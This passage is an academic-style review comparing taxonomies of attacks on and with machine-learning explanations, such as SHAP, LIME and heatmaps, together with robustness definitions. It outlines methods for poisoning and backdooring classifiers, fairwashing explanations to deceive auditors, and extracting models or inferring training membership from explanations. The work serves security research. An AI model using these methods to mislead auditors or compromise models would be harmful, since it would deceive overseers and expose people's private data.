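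After earlier work on attacking explanations, Kuppa and Le-Khac used explanations to attack models in 2021. They took counterfactual explanations from a malware classifier, found the features that most affected its decisions, and used them to poison its training data more efficiently. They also used counterfactuals to copy a model and to infer whose data it was trained on. The explanations were genuine, so neither "I" nor "CI" describes these attacks.

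### Users, designers and adversaries

Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, made room for such attacks by classifying the uses of explanations instead of the changes to them. They reviewed more than 300 papers and built their taxonomy on 75 of these. It connects three kinds of people with four objectives:

| Objective | Who pursues it | Example |
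|---|---|---|
| User assistance | model users | an analyst finds out why a program was labelled malicious |
| Model verification | model designers | a developer checks that a detector relies on meaningful features |
| Explanation verification and robustness | model designers | a developer tests whether explanations withstand altered inputs |
| Offensive use of explanations | adversaries | an attacker looks for weaknesses in the detector |

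Attacks on explanations, such as Ghorbani and colleagues' altered photographs, come under the third objective, which belongs to the defenders, even though Nadeem and colleagues say that adversaries may attack the explanation method itself. They belong there because a designer who studies a distorted heatmap learns how far to trust the method, while the attacker who distorted it isn't using it to learn anything.

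Classifying by purpose can separate attacks that work in much the same way. Lin and colleagues planted backdoor triggers in images to see whether heatmaps would find them, which counts as verification. Severi and colleagues' backdoor in malware detectors counts as offensive use. They chose its triggers with SHAP, and the attack succeeded up to three times as often as one guided by a simple search without explanations.

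Nadeem and colleagues also noted three weaknesses when discussing robustness, but did not turn them into categories. These weaknesses correspond to the attack types Noppel and Wressnegger set out in 2024.

Nadeem and colleagues divide offensive use by the standard security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but treat the last two as one group. Attacks on confidentiality reveal the model or its training data. Attacks on integrity make the model give the outcome the attacker wants, and attacks on availability keep legitimate users from getting meaningful outputs. In one example, Demetrio and colleagues used integrated gradients to find a few bytes in a malware file's header that they could alter to evade detection. In another, Wu and colleagues built a player for competitive games that observed which of its own actions the opponent paid most attention to, then altered those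 actions to confuse the opponent.

An adversary in this scheme "intends to harm an organization by compromising the ML pipeline". This definition leaves out a company that fairwashes its own model. Nadeem and colleagues mention fairwashing as a risk of relying on post-hoc explanations, but the person responsible would be a model designer, whom the scheme otherwise treats as a defender. Heo and colleagues' attacker, who retrains a network to deceive a regulator, is left out for the same reason.

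Legitimate users and adversaries read explanations in much the same way but with opposite intentions, so a system can't easily serve one and refuse the other. Seventeen of the reviewed studies did not specify whom their explanations were for. Only 14% of the reviewed work included a user study, and those studies had a median of eight participants, so there is little evidence about what security analysts would notice if someone tampered with an explanation.

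### What a truthful explanation gives away

*A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer and colleagues, 2024) reviews over 70 publications, up to March 2024, and divides them into attacks on explanations ("attacks on XAI") and attacks that use explanations ("XAI-enhanced attacks"). It adopts the notation of Baniecki and Biecek, who had listed membership inference but could not name anything it changed. The new scheme puts membership inference in a branch for attacks on privacy, together with model inversion and model extraction.

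Membership inference reveals whether a record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. One method is based on the assumption that the model's predictions and explanations vary less for records in that data. Shokri and colleagues found that gradient-based explanations created a considerable risk of membership inference for tabular data, but not for images.

Model inversion reconstructs private inputs from what the system returns. For example, an attacker may be able to recover a recognisable face from a face classifier's predictions and heatmaps. Of the explanation methods Zhao and colleagues tested, layer-wise relevance propagation leaked the least, followed by plain gradients and class activation maps, and gradients multiplied by the input leaked the most.

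In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's behaviour by sending it inputs, recording the answers and training a substitute on them. Milli and colleagues needed 10 queries that returned gradients to reach 95% accuracy with a network for handwritten digits, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. Aïvodji and colleagues also used explanations, in this case counterfactual ones, to build copies that agreed with the original on more than 90% of inputs after 250 queries.

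Accurate gradients help an attacker reconstruct the earlier function, max(3·x1, 3·x2). If the attacker sends (0.51, 0.50) and receives the output 1.53 with the gradient (3, 0), the function near that point must be 3·x1. A second query at (0.50, 0.51) reveals 3·x2 in the same way. The attacker then only has to work out how the two terms combine. If each query had returned only a "yes", the attacker would have learned almost nothing.

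The other branch of XAI-enhanced attacks is stronger evasion, in which an attacker uses explanations to cause a wrong prediction. The explanations show which pixels matter, and the attacker changes only those. Pachl and colleagues report that the success rate stays high even though fewer pixels are changed. They consider such attacks easier to carry out than attacks on explanations, most of which assume that the attacker knows the model's weights.

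Pachl and colleagues define XAI-enhanced attacks by their results as well as by their use of explanations. Their formula requires a wrong prediction, usually with an explanation similar to the original, though the explanation may also change. An attacker can keep the heatmap similar to the original without using a heatmap to choose which pixels to alter. Altering a photograph so that it gets a wrong label but keeps its heatmap therefore counts as an XAI-enhanced attack, but backdooring the network to get the same result counts as an attack on XAI, under model manipulation. Kuppa and Le-Khac's 2020 paper appears in both halves of the tables.

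The backdoor by Severi and colleagues shows that the boundary between attacking explanations and using them to attack a model is unstable. Nadeem and colleagues classify it as offensive use because the attackers used SHAP to design it. Pachl and colleagues list it among attacks on XAI, although its purpose was to get malware past a detector. They also seem to report finding no studies in which explanations strengthened poisoning or backdoor attacks, although the study by Severi and colleagues is one.

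### Tactics, techniques and procedures

Mia and Pritom take the structure of their classification from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains and security teams use widely. They adapt its three levels to explanations of tabular data. A tactic is the attacker's goal, a technique is the general method, and a procedure is one concrete attack. They name three tactics: a fairwashed explanation, a manipulated explanation and a backdoor. Their four techniques, which largely follow Baniecki and Biecek, are adversarial models, adversarial examples, data manipulation and model manipulation.

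They tested six published attacks, all in the prediction-preserving form, on data about phishing, network intrusions, malware and fraudulent online shops. The datasets ranged from 1,140 to more than 235,000 records. The models were a logistic regression, boosted decision trees and two neural networks, although not every attack ran on all four.

| Procedure | Technique | Tactic | Explanation attacked | Result |
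|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output shuffling | data manipulation, adversarial model | fairwashed | SHAP | hid the feature in one of three variants shown |
| Scaffolding | adversarial model | fairwashed, backdoor | SHAP, LIME | effective on all four datasets |
| Makrut | model manipulation | fairwashed | LIME | effective on all four datasets |
| Biased sampling | data manipulation | fairwashed | global SHAP | strongest for two of four SHAP variants |
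| Data poisoning | adversarial example | manipulated | SHAP | hardly changed the ranking |
| Black box | adversarial example | manipulated | gradient-based | 8% success on one dataset, 0% on three |

For the fairwashing attacks, Mia and Pritom chose one feature in each dataset to hide, such as whether a website uses HTTPS or whether a network session included failed logins. They call these features "protected", a term that normally refers to attributes such as race. Hiding a failed login could lead an analyst to dismiss a real intrusion, but it has nothing to do with fairness.

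Slack and colleagues' substitute model, called scaffolding here, gave some of the clearest results. On the online-shop data, the protected feature ranked first in more than 60% of SHAP explanations of the biased model, but lower in those of the substitute. In the LIME explanations, it always ranked third for the biased model and dropped out of the top five for the substitute. The Makrut attack on the intrusion data was less convincing. The failed-login feature's average importance fell from 0.35 to 0.14, but it still ranked third, and the model's F1 score fell from 82.1 to 76.9. A defender who tracked the detector's accuracy might well notice such a drop.

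The last row shows Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack. Mia and Pritom ran it on 50 samples from each dataset and counted it as successful when the prediction stayed the same and the explanation came close enough to the target. It succeeded only on four online shops, and it took 22 hours to process the 50 malware samples. The original paper did not include code, so Mia and Pritom rebuilt the main steps and used different data and a different model. The gap between the published 97.5% success rate and their near-zero result could come from the reconstruction as much as from the attack. At the least, it shows that a single published success rate is a poor guide to results on other data.

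They conclude that the fairwashing attacks worked and the manipulation attacks did not, but they judged the two groups differently. A fairwashing attack succeeded if it hid the importance of the protected feature, with no fixed threshold. For the manipulation attacks, they also compared the order of the features before and after with Spearman's rank correlation,

r = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of features and dᵢ is how many places feature i moved. The malware data had 29 features after processing. If the two most important ones swap places and nothing else moves, r is 1 − 12/24,360, or 0.9995. A change at the top of the list, which readers notice most, would therefore look like no change at all. The data-poisoning attack on this dataset scored 0.92 and moved mainly the lower-ranked features, so it probably did fail, but r alone couldn't establish that.

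The definition of a fairwashed explanation is also hard to satisfy with SHAP. It requires the protected feature's score to be nearly zero and every other score to stay nearly the same, but SHAP scores and the base value must sum to the output. Suppose the protected feature scores 0.3 and two others score 0.2 and 0.1, so the output is 0.6 above the base value. If the attacker reduces the 0.3 to zero without changing the prediction or the base value, the other two scores must rise by a total of 0.3. A single SHAP explanation can meet the definition only if the base value changes, the protected feature's score was already small, or many features share the difference.

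The three levels make it clear that different techniques can serve one goal, but Mia and Pritom mix the levels. They list a backdoor as a tactic beside fairwashed and manipulated explanations, although it is a way of producing a false explanation and, by their own account, results in one of those two. The procedure called "data poisoning" alters inputs to a finished model, so it uses the technique "adversarial example".

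Mia and Pritom also assign each procedure to a type of attacker, but their use of "auditor" is confusing. They list the auditor as the attacker in Laberge and colleagues' biased sampling, where the company selects the data to deceive the auditor. For Makrut, their table names the auditor, while their text describes a model developer who alters the parameters. Someone using the scheme to decide whom to guard against would get the wrong answer at least for biased sampling.

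### Attacking an explanation or exploiting it

A hospital that adds heatmaps to a diagnostic model takes on two new risks. An attacker could make the heatmaps misleading, or use accurate ones to find out whose scans were in the training data. The strongest reason to classify these risks together is that neither would exist in this form without the explanations, and whoever assesses the system has to consider both. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security* (2022) takes this approach, discussing attacks that exploit explanations together with other attacks on explainable systems.

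In their review of the field, Alshudukhi and Humayun (2025) call the exploitation of explanations a critical new vulnerability. Sánchez Collado's dissertation (2026) examines how explanations change the threats to smart grids from the attacker's side. *Balancing Explainability Strength And Privacy* (2026) points out that unusual combinations of behaviour in an explanation can expose a person even after all names and other identifiers are removed, and that researchers have paid this risk comparatively little attention.

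The case for leaving exploitation out is that it calls for different defences. Pachl and colleagues recommend digital signatures, among other measures, to show that nobody has altered an explanation since the system produced it. Signatures don't stop a competitor from using genuine explanations to copy a model. Restricting access to detailed explanations would help against the competitor, but not against a company that shows a regulator false ones. The two aims can even conflict, because a developer might protect a model by giving vaguer explanations, which would make it harder for an auditor to detect bias in the model.

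These attacks also have different victims. A false explanation harms the person who believes it, or someone affected by that person's decision. Model extraction harms the model's owner, and membership inference harms people whose records were in the training data, even if they never see an explanation.

It is better to classify attacks by whether the attacker has a goal for the explanation than by whether the attack involves one. Someone who uses gradients to copy a model needs them to be accurate, but doesn't mind what they are. Severi and colleagues used explanations to make malware pass as harmless, but had no goal for the explanation that would accompany that prediction, so they attacked the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked the explanation, because they steered heatmaps towards an image of their choice.

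Some attackers exploit one explanation and manipulate another. For example, an attacker might read a heatmap to decide which pixels to alter, then keep the new heatmap close to the old one. Such an attack needs two entries, one for what the attacker wanted from the explanation and one for what the attacker learned from it. Noppel and Wressnegger's grid could supply the first. Model extraction would come under "ignore" for both the prediction and the explanation, a combination that they don't count as an attack because nothing in the system changes. For the second entry, Pachl and colleagues' privacy categories already distinguish between learning how a model behaves, what a private input looked like and whether a record was in the training data.

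## Preserved or altered and how the objectives compare

Most of the authors discussed so far separate attackers who change the explanation from attackers who keep it unchanged, but they don't share a vocabulary. The closest equivalents are:

| Type | Backdoor variant | Vadillo and colleagues | Kuppa and Le-Khac | Mia and Pritom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | fooling explanations | A.1 | I-attack | all three tactics |
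| Dual | red herring | A.2, sometimes A.3 | CI-attack | no tactic |
| Explanation-preserving | full disguise | A.3 | CI-attack, on a broad reading | no tactic |

The backdoor variants match the types directly, but the other columns match less neatly.

Vadillo and colleagues recognised all three types when they reviewed earlier attacks in 2021. Their own cases depend on whether a person who agreed with the original explanation also agrees with the new one, so every A.1 attack is prediction-preserving, every A.2 attack is dual, and every explanation-preserving attack is A.3. The reverse doesn't hold. An attack that moves a heatmap from a dog's head to its body and keeps the label "dog" is prediction-preserving, but it isn't A.1 if a person accepts the new heatmap as readily as the old one. A dual attack with an acceptable new explanation is A.3, as with the Labrador that the network relabelled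 as a Doberman.

Mia and Pritom mention CI-attacks, but none of the three tactics they describe is one. Their backdoor formula also introduces a triggered input x′ but mistakenly compares the original and altered models only on the clean input x. As written, the formula describes a model whose explanations are false without any trigger, which fits Heo and colleagues' retrained networks better than a backdoor.

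### The five test attacks

Four of the five test attacks are purely prediction-preserving, but what the attackers kept fixed differs:

| Attack | Type | What stayed fixed | How the authors judged the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues: altered photographs | prediction-preserving | the predicted class of each image | overlap of the top pixels, shift of the heatmap's centre |
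| Heo and colleagues: retrained networks | prediction-preserving | accuracy over the validation set, roughly | numerical thresholds |
| Baniecki and colleagues: doctored audit data | prediction-preserving | the model | change in the plot |
| Noppel and colleagues: backdoors | all three, by variant | the correct label or the original explanation | mean squared error |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani: misleading rules | prediction-preserving | the model | whether people trusted the model |

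Ghorbani and colleagues' attack is also untargeted. Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) describe it in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* as changing the explanation "without any specific target".

Even for a single input, "the same prediction" can mean similar outputs or only the same predicted class. Baniecki and Biecek write the general adversarial example with similar outputs, f(x) ≈ f(x′), but describe Ghorbani and colleagues' attack as requiring only the same class. If the winning class's score falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the class stays the same but the output has changed a lot. According to Mia and Pritom, the Makrut attack exploits this difference by training a model to give every input the same label as the original model but different probabilities. LIME fits its linear model to the probabilities, so its explanation can change without any label changing. For whole models, the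 looser standards of ε-accuracy and ε-agreement apply.

### When five scores barely move

Deciding whether an explanation has changed is harder. Suppose an explanation method scores five features (0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.19) before an attack and (0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.21) after it. The scores differ by only 0.04 in total, but the most important feature has become the least important.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose an attacker flattens the scores of four features from (0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02) to (0.30, 0.26, 0.24, 0.20). The order is the same, but a reader who thought that one feature decided almost everything would now think that all four mattered about equally. Common measures disagree about which of these explanations has changed:

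| Measure | Value for identical explanations | Swapped scores | Flattened scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm distance (L1) | 0 | 0.04 | 1.20 |
| Top-1 overlap | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Structural similarity | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

A norm distance combines the differences between individual scores. The L1 norm adds up their absolute values, and the L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Mean squared error, which is closely related to the L2 norm, averages the squared differences.

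Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two explanations have in common. It depends heavily on k. For the swapped scores, the overlap is 0% at k = 1 but 75% at k = 4, because the three middle features stay in the top four.

Rank correlation compares the order of all the features and ignores the sizes of their scores. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. The short formula that Mia and Pritom use, which sums the squared rank differences, is exact only when no scores are tied. For the swapped scores, it would give −0.6 instead of −1. Kendall's tau is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Seven of the ten pairs have reversed and three are tied, so tau is −0.7, or −1 if the tied pairs are left out.

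Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the average, the spread and the pattern of two sets of values:

SSIM(a, b) = [(2·μ_a·μ_b + c₁)(2·σ_ab + c₂)] / [(μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂)]

μ is an average, σ² a variance and σ_ab the covariance, which is negative when one set tends to rise where the other falls. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. For images, software usually computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results, but five scores can be treated as one window. With the usual constants for values between 0 and 1 (0.0001 and 0.0009), the swapped scores get 0.84, which looks like a fairly close match. The score is this high because the scores being compared vary so little that c₂ outweighs their variances.

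Heatmap software often stretches the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The swapped scores then become (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1). Their SSIM falls from 0.84 to −0.99, and their mean squared error rises from 0.00016 to 0.4. A paper that reports a distance between explanations therefore also needs to report their scaling.

### Which measures the attackers use

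Researchers have not settled on one measure for comparing explanations. In their 2024 *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger cite nine works, including Ghorbani and colleagues' paper, in favour of comparing them only by rank, for example with top-k overlap or Kendall's tau. They mention SSIM only for measuring changes to input images.

Some attackers build the measure into the objective. Mia and Pritom describe a data-poisoning attack on SHAP that combines the L1 distance between the scores with a Kendall distance between the orderings. They include the ordering because people who read SHAP values look mainly at the most and least important features. Kuppa and Le-Khac used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions. Treated as distributions, the swapped scores have a divergence of about 0.002 and the flattened ones about 0.80, so an attacker minimising this measure would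 treat the swap as almost no change.

Under Mia and Pritom's definition, a manipulated explanation must differ from the original by more than a threshold δ and be close to one the attacker has chosen. The attacker sets δ, and the definition allows any distance measure that suits the setup. With the L1 distance and δ = 0.1, the swapped scores don't count as manipulated. An attacker who had changed the prediction could then claim to have preserved the explanation, although comparing only the top feature would show a complete change.

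In *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, Nur and Sadat (2024) altered ImageNet photographs with two standard methods that target only the prediction. The accuracy of the network, EfficientNetV2B0, fell from 89.94% to 58.73% with one method and to 45.50% with the other. They explained the predictions with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and LIME, then compared each explanation with a mask of the object drawn by a segmentation model, using root mean square error and intersection over union (the area two regions share, divided by the total area they cover). Neither measure changed appreciably. Nur and Sadat suggest that the measures may not be sensitive enough to reveal the attack, so an explanation that appears preserved may have been altered.

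A simpler possible reason is that Nur and Sadat compared the explanations before and after the attack with the mask, rather than with each other. If the mask covers 100 pixels, and the original heatmap highlights the left 50 and the new one the right 50, each has an intersection over union of 0.5 with the mask but 0 with the other. The figures don't establish that the explanations stayed the same, although they may have. Nur and Sadat also kept only pictures with a single object and a clear mask, which makes a heatmap more likely to stay on the object even when the label is wrong. Because the attacks ignored the explanation, they are prediction-only by objective whatever happened to the heatmaps.

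### What a robust system has to guarantee

The attacker's objective also determines what a defender should demand of a system. Noppel and Wressnegger write each demand as R|C. The restriction R specifies which pairs of inputs the demand covers, and the constraint C specifies how similar their explanations must be. They build the demands, which they call robustness notions, from five conditions:

| Name | Role | Condition |
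|---|---|---|
| LOC | restriction | the inputs are at most δ apart |
| CLSEQ | restriction | the inputs have the same predicted class |
| EXPLSIM | constraint | the explanations differ by at most ε |
| EXPLEQ | constraint | the explanations are equal |
| LIP | constraint | the explanations differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs |

The comparison between two explanations allows all the scores in one of them to be multiplied by the same positive number γ, so doubling every score counts as no change.

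A commonly used notion is LOC+CLSEQ|EXPLSIM, or local similarity of explanations within one class. It requires any two nearby inputs with the same prediction to have similar explanations. The predictions must match because an explanation gives the reasons for a particular prediction. If a model labels two similar photographs "dog" and "cat", the explanations may reasonably differ because they explain different predictions.

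A system can satisfy a notion around one input x, when only pairs that include x are tested, or in general, when all pairs are tested. With its gradient as the explanation, max(3·x1, 3·x2) can satisfy a notion around one input without satisfying it in general. At (0.9, 0.1) the gradient is (3, 0), and it stays the same until an input crosses the line x1 = x2, about 0.57 away. The function is therefore LOC|EXPLEQ-robust around that input for any smaller δ. At (0.51, 0.50), the line is only 0.007 away, and other inputs lie closer still, so no single positive δ works for all of them. Noppel and Wressnegger describe a certificate that works in the same way for piecewise linear networks, by calculating the largest distance from an input within which the gradient must stay constant.

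### The Lipschitz bound

LIP, or Lipschitz continuity, limits how fast an explanation can change as the input changes. If the Lipschitz constant K is 20 and two inputs are at most δ = 0.01 apart, their explanations can differ by at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. A LOC|LIP-robust system is therefore also LOC|EXPLSIM-robust for any ε of at least Kδ. The lemma in the 2024 paper is printed with ε ≤ Kδ, but its proof and the hierarchy diagram both give ε ≥ Kδ. The printed condition would be wrong because, with ε = 0.1, K = 20 would still allow an explanation to change by 0.15, which is more than ε.

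The implication doesn't hold in reverse. An explanation that jumps by 0.1 between arbitrarily close inputs stays within ε = 0.2, but no K is large enough for it.

The gradient of the max function jumps in this way. It is (3, 0) on one side of the line and (0, 3) on the other, and even with the best choice of γ, the distance between the two gradients is more than 3. The inputs (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) are about 0.014 apart, so K would have to be more than 212. For inputs a hundred times closer together, K would have to be more than 21,000. Restricting the comparison to one class doesn't help, because the answer is "yes" on both sides.

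SHAP does satisfy LIP for the same model. If absent features count as zero and no feature is negative, K = 3.5 is enough. But moving the input from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51) changes which feature SHAP ranks first. A Lipschitz bound on norm distance limits how far the scores can move, but a small permitted movement can still reverse the order of two nearly equal scores.

Smoothing the model can make the gradient satisfy LIP as well. Noppel and Wressnegger describe replacing the ReLU function, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth approximation whose parameter β controls how closely it follows the original. The max function has a similar approximation:

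f_β(x1, x2) = (1/β)·log(e^(3β·x1) + e^(3β·x2))

With β = 10, the gradient is about (1.72, 1.28) at (0.51, 0.50) and (1.28, 1.72) at (0.50, 0.51). K = 45 now suffices, and the explanation shows that both features matter, which is closer to the truth than (3, 0). However, the model is slightly different, and its output here is 1.59 instead of 1.53. A larger β reduces this error but raises the required K, which is 4.5β.

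### How the notions are ordered

Noppel and Wressnegger arrange the notions in a hierarchy where stricter notions imply weaker ones. Adding a restriction weakens a notion because it leaves fewer pairs to check. Thus LOC|EXPLSIM implies LOC+CLSEQ|EXPLSIM, but not the other way round.

If the input space is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two inputs stays inside it, LOC|LIP with a given K implies LIP with the same K. The line between two distant inputs can be divided into steps shorter than δ. The bound holds for each step, and the step lengths add up to the full distance, so the bound also holds between the two inputs. With EXPLSIM, ten steps would allow a total difference of 10ε, so local similarity doesn't ensure similarity everywhere.

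Local equality does extend to all inputs, however, if a continuous path connects any two of them. If the explanation can't change at any small step along a path, the system has to give every input the same explanation. For this reason, Noppel and Wressnegger regard unrestricted EXPLEQ as too strict to be useful. They also dismiss unrestricted EXPLSIM, which would make all explanations nearly alike, and CLSEQ|EXPLEQ, which would permit only one explanation per class.

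A notion also includes a measure of distance. Levine and colleagues guaranteed, with a chosen probability, that an explanation's top-k features would overlap by a certain amount within a fixed radius. This fits LOC|EXPLSIM if top-k overlap replaces a norm. But two explanations with the same top features and different scores then count as identical, so top-k overlap isn't a true distance. Proofs that rely on the properties of distances may therefore not carry over.

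Researchers have used the same name for several of these notions. Noppel and Wressnegger found that Wang and colleagues used "attributional robustness" for LIP and LOC|LIP around an input, while Ivankay and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues used it for LOC+CLSEQ|EXPLSIM. An explanation method with many small jumps could satisfy the second definition and fail the first for every K. Guarantees may not be comparable even when two papers use the same notion, because a guarantee for δ = 0.01 doesn't cover inputs that are 0.05 apart.

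### Demands that conflict

A defender who expects an attacker to preserve the prediction can use LOC+CLSEQ|EXPLSIM, which requires similar explanations for nearby inputs with the same class. A dual attacker changes the class as well as the explanation, so this requirement doesn't cover the altered input. The defender then has to drop CLSEQ and require similar explanations for all nearby inputs.

That demand helps an explanation-preserving attacker, who wants a wrong prediction to come with the original explanation. To stop this attacker, the defender could require the explanation to change noticeably whenever the class changes, but that would help an untargeted dual attacker, who wants the explanation to change as much as possible.

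For some pairs of inputs, the two demands contradict each other. Suppose the defender requires explanations of nearby inputs to differ by at most 0.2, and explanations of inputs with different classes to differ by more than 0.5. No explanation method can satisfy both for two nearby inputs with different classes. Both demands can be met only if the model's predicted class doesn't change within the radius δ, so that no such pairs exist. This may partly explain why ordinary adversarial training worked so well in Hahnemann and colleagues' experiments, although it doesn't account for the protection against prediction-preserving attacks, in which the class never changes. Noppel and Wressnegger leave open how far the demands conflict in practice.

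All these notions compare two inputs given to the same fixed system, so a system can satisfy them and still give false explanations. If Heo and colleagues' frame attack worked perfectly, the retrained network would satisfy even EXPLSIM without restrictions, because its false explanations would all be nearly alike.

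## Input, data, model or system and how the attack points compare

When a hospital's heatmaps are misleading, investigators need to know what the attacker changed and when. The attacker may have altered the scans, the network or its training images, either years earlier or that morning. Most classifications use a single label for both what was changed and when, which explains much of their disagreement about individual attacks.

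### What changed and when

In their *SoK*, Nadeem and colleagues divide attacks by phase. Attackers poison data during training, and they evade the model or extract private information during deployment. This division has no clear place for attacks that change a trained model before deployment, like the one by Heo and colleagues. The backdoors in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* don't fit into one phase either, because the attacker changes the model first and the input later. Nadeem and colleagues assign backdoors to the training phase as a special kind of poisoning.

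Three periods are enough to classify the five test attacks by when they happen. During training, the victim's model acquires its parameters. During deployment, someone hands over, checks and installs the finished model. During evasion time, which comes last, the model is in use.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues: altered photographs | the input | evasion time |
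| Heo and colleagues: retrained networks | the model | deployment |
| Baniecki and colleagues: doctored audit data | the data used to compute the plot | deployment |
| Noppel and colleagues: backdoors | the model, then the input | deployment, then evasion time |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani: misleading rules | the explanation | deployment |

Both retraining attacks are classified under deployment because the attacker starts from a trained network. If the attacker instead trained the victim's network from scratch, the change would happen during training, but the victim would receive much the same network.

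An attacker can also change the same component at different times. Noppel points out that an attacker may corrupt a model early in training, replace all or part of it later, or tamper with it through the hardware it runs on. All three are model manipulation, but an inspection at installation can't reveal later damage.

Noppel and Wressnegger's 2024 *SoK* classifies attacks by component, but defences by whether they apply during training or operation. During training, the defender can check the dataset, check the model, choose a robust architecture and train it robustly. During operation, the defender can check inputs, monitor the model and compare its outputs with its inputs. Monitoring has to continue because a backdoor may go unnoticed until someone triggers it.

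The attacker's effort also depends on timing. An attacker who tailors changes to each input has to repeat the work every time. Noppel reports that altering ten images to mislead Grad-CAM took about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Building a backdoor takes more work at the start, but adding its trigger to an image takes almost no computation.

### Attacks that the classifications place differently

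Four attacks show how far the labels diverge. The entries come from the authors' own tables, which do not always match their text.

| Attack | Baniecki and Biecek | *SoK* (2024) | Noppel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues (2020): substitute model | model | system | system |
| Zhang, Gao and Su (2021): poisoned training data | data and model | model | dataset |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani: misleading rules | explanation | system | system |
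| Baniecki and colleagues: doctored audit data | data | not listed | not listed |

Slack and colleagues replaced a model with a substitute that behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use. Baniecki and Biecek treat the substitute as a single model. Noppel and Wressnegger call the attack system manipulation, although they also count replacing a model with one of any design as model manipulation, and the new model could contain several smaller ones. The introduction to their *SoK* cites the attack as an example of both categories.

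The dissertation has the same double citation. Noppel also gives a scaffolding attack as an example of system manipulation and attributes it to a 2021 work by Slack and colleagues. But in his table he marks the black-box attack in that work as a change to the model.

One way to settle such cases is to ask whether the attack would still work if the auditor ran the explanation method personally. Slack and colleagues' substitute model would still deceive the auditor, because LIME would run correctly but receive misleading outputs. An operator who reports explanations of some other model could no longer deceive the auditor that way. By this test, Slack and colleagues changed the model, and "system manipulation" describes what the operator did.

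In Baniecki and Biecek's survey, the category "adversarial model" covers both kinds of attack. It also includes Merrer and Trédan's work on an online service that responds to requests for explanations with explanations of a surrogate model. In their experiments, users needed an impractically large number of queries to detect the deception.

Mia and Pritom also list "adversarial model" as a technique. Noppel writes that their techniques correspond to all four of his attack points, but his timeline of related work lists only inputs, datasets and models for them. The timeline matches their techniques better if an adversarial model counts as a model.

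Noppel marks four works as system manipulation and lists all of them under fairwashing, a label for the attacker's purpose. The other three entries in the fairwashing table are attacks that change only the model.

The disagreement over Lakkaraju and Bastani is mostly about how specific the label should be. Noppel and Wressnegger count the explanation as part of the system, while Baniecki and Biecek name the explanation itself. Baniecki and Biecek's label is more informative, since "system" could also mean that the attacker replaced the model.

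"Fidelity" has two meanings here. In Noppel and Wressnegger's sense, the bail model has perfect fidelity because nobody changed its predictions. Lakkaraju and Bastani measure how closely their rules match the model, and their figures are slightly lower.

Zhang, Gao and Su's attack has different labels because the attacker changes the training data to change the model. The *SoK* table records the change to the model, while the dissertation's table records what the attacker changed directly. Baniecki and Biecek record both. Noppel's introduction also cites the attack under both dataset and model manipulation, although his table marks only the dataset.

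A defender has reason to record both steps, because checking the source of the training data could prevent the attack, while testing the finished model could only detect it. It is still better to classify attacks by the attacker's own action, because otherwise every poisoning attack would also count as model manipulation.

### Data that only the explanation uses

The doctored audit data doesn't fit a scheme that covers only explanations of single predictions. The explanation method in the *SoK* takes one input and the model, so its formula doesn't include a dataset like the X in Baniecki and Biecek's g(f, X).

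Some explanations of single predictions also depend on such a dataset. SHAP estimates the model's output when some features are unknown, usually by filling them in from background data. The earlier calculation for max(3·x1, 3·x2) at (0.51, 0.50) filled in zeros and gave scores of 0.78 for x1 and 0.75 for x2. Suppose the background data is instead a single row, (0, 0.5). The output is then 1.50 before any feature is known. Revealing x1 raises it to 1.53 whether or not x2 is known, and revealing x2 never changes it. The scores fall to 0.03 for x1 and 0 for x2, so x2 now looks irrelevant, although the input and the model are the same.

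In earlier work, Baniecki and Biecek attacked SHAP by altering the data used to compute it. In their survey, they list that attack under both global and local explanations, and note that manipulating a global explanation can also change local ones. A scheme limited to explanations of single predictions therefore still needs a category for this data.

Background data used only in explanations would fit better in a category of its own. Noppel and Wressnegger could treat it as a setting of the explanation method, which would make changing it system manipulation, but that would group a developer who only gives an auditor manipulated data with attackers who control the whole system. A separate category would also distinguish two attacks that the survey calls "data poisoning", one on the data a model learns from and one on the data used to explain it afterwards.

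### Why poisoning got its own category late

In their *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger still treated poisoning as a form of model manipulation and wrote that it was not immediately apparent how an attacker could mislead explanations by changing only inputs or labels. The victim's training usually rewards correct labels and ignores explanations. Heo and colleagues ran the training themselves, so they could add a term for the explanation to the loss, but an attacker who only supplies data can't.

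Noppel describes a 2024 master's thesis in which a student tried to get around this by adjusting the training images in each batch (the examples a network processes in one training step). The student wanted the victim's ordinary training to change the parameters much as an objective that included the explanation would. Each batch took about 100 optimisation steps to prepare.

The attack worked only in some settings, and Noppel calls it neither efficient nor stable. Small changes in the victim's training could stop it, apparently because the right adjustment for a batch depends on the network's parameters at that point. Differences early in training could therefore make later batches unsuitable.

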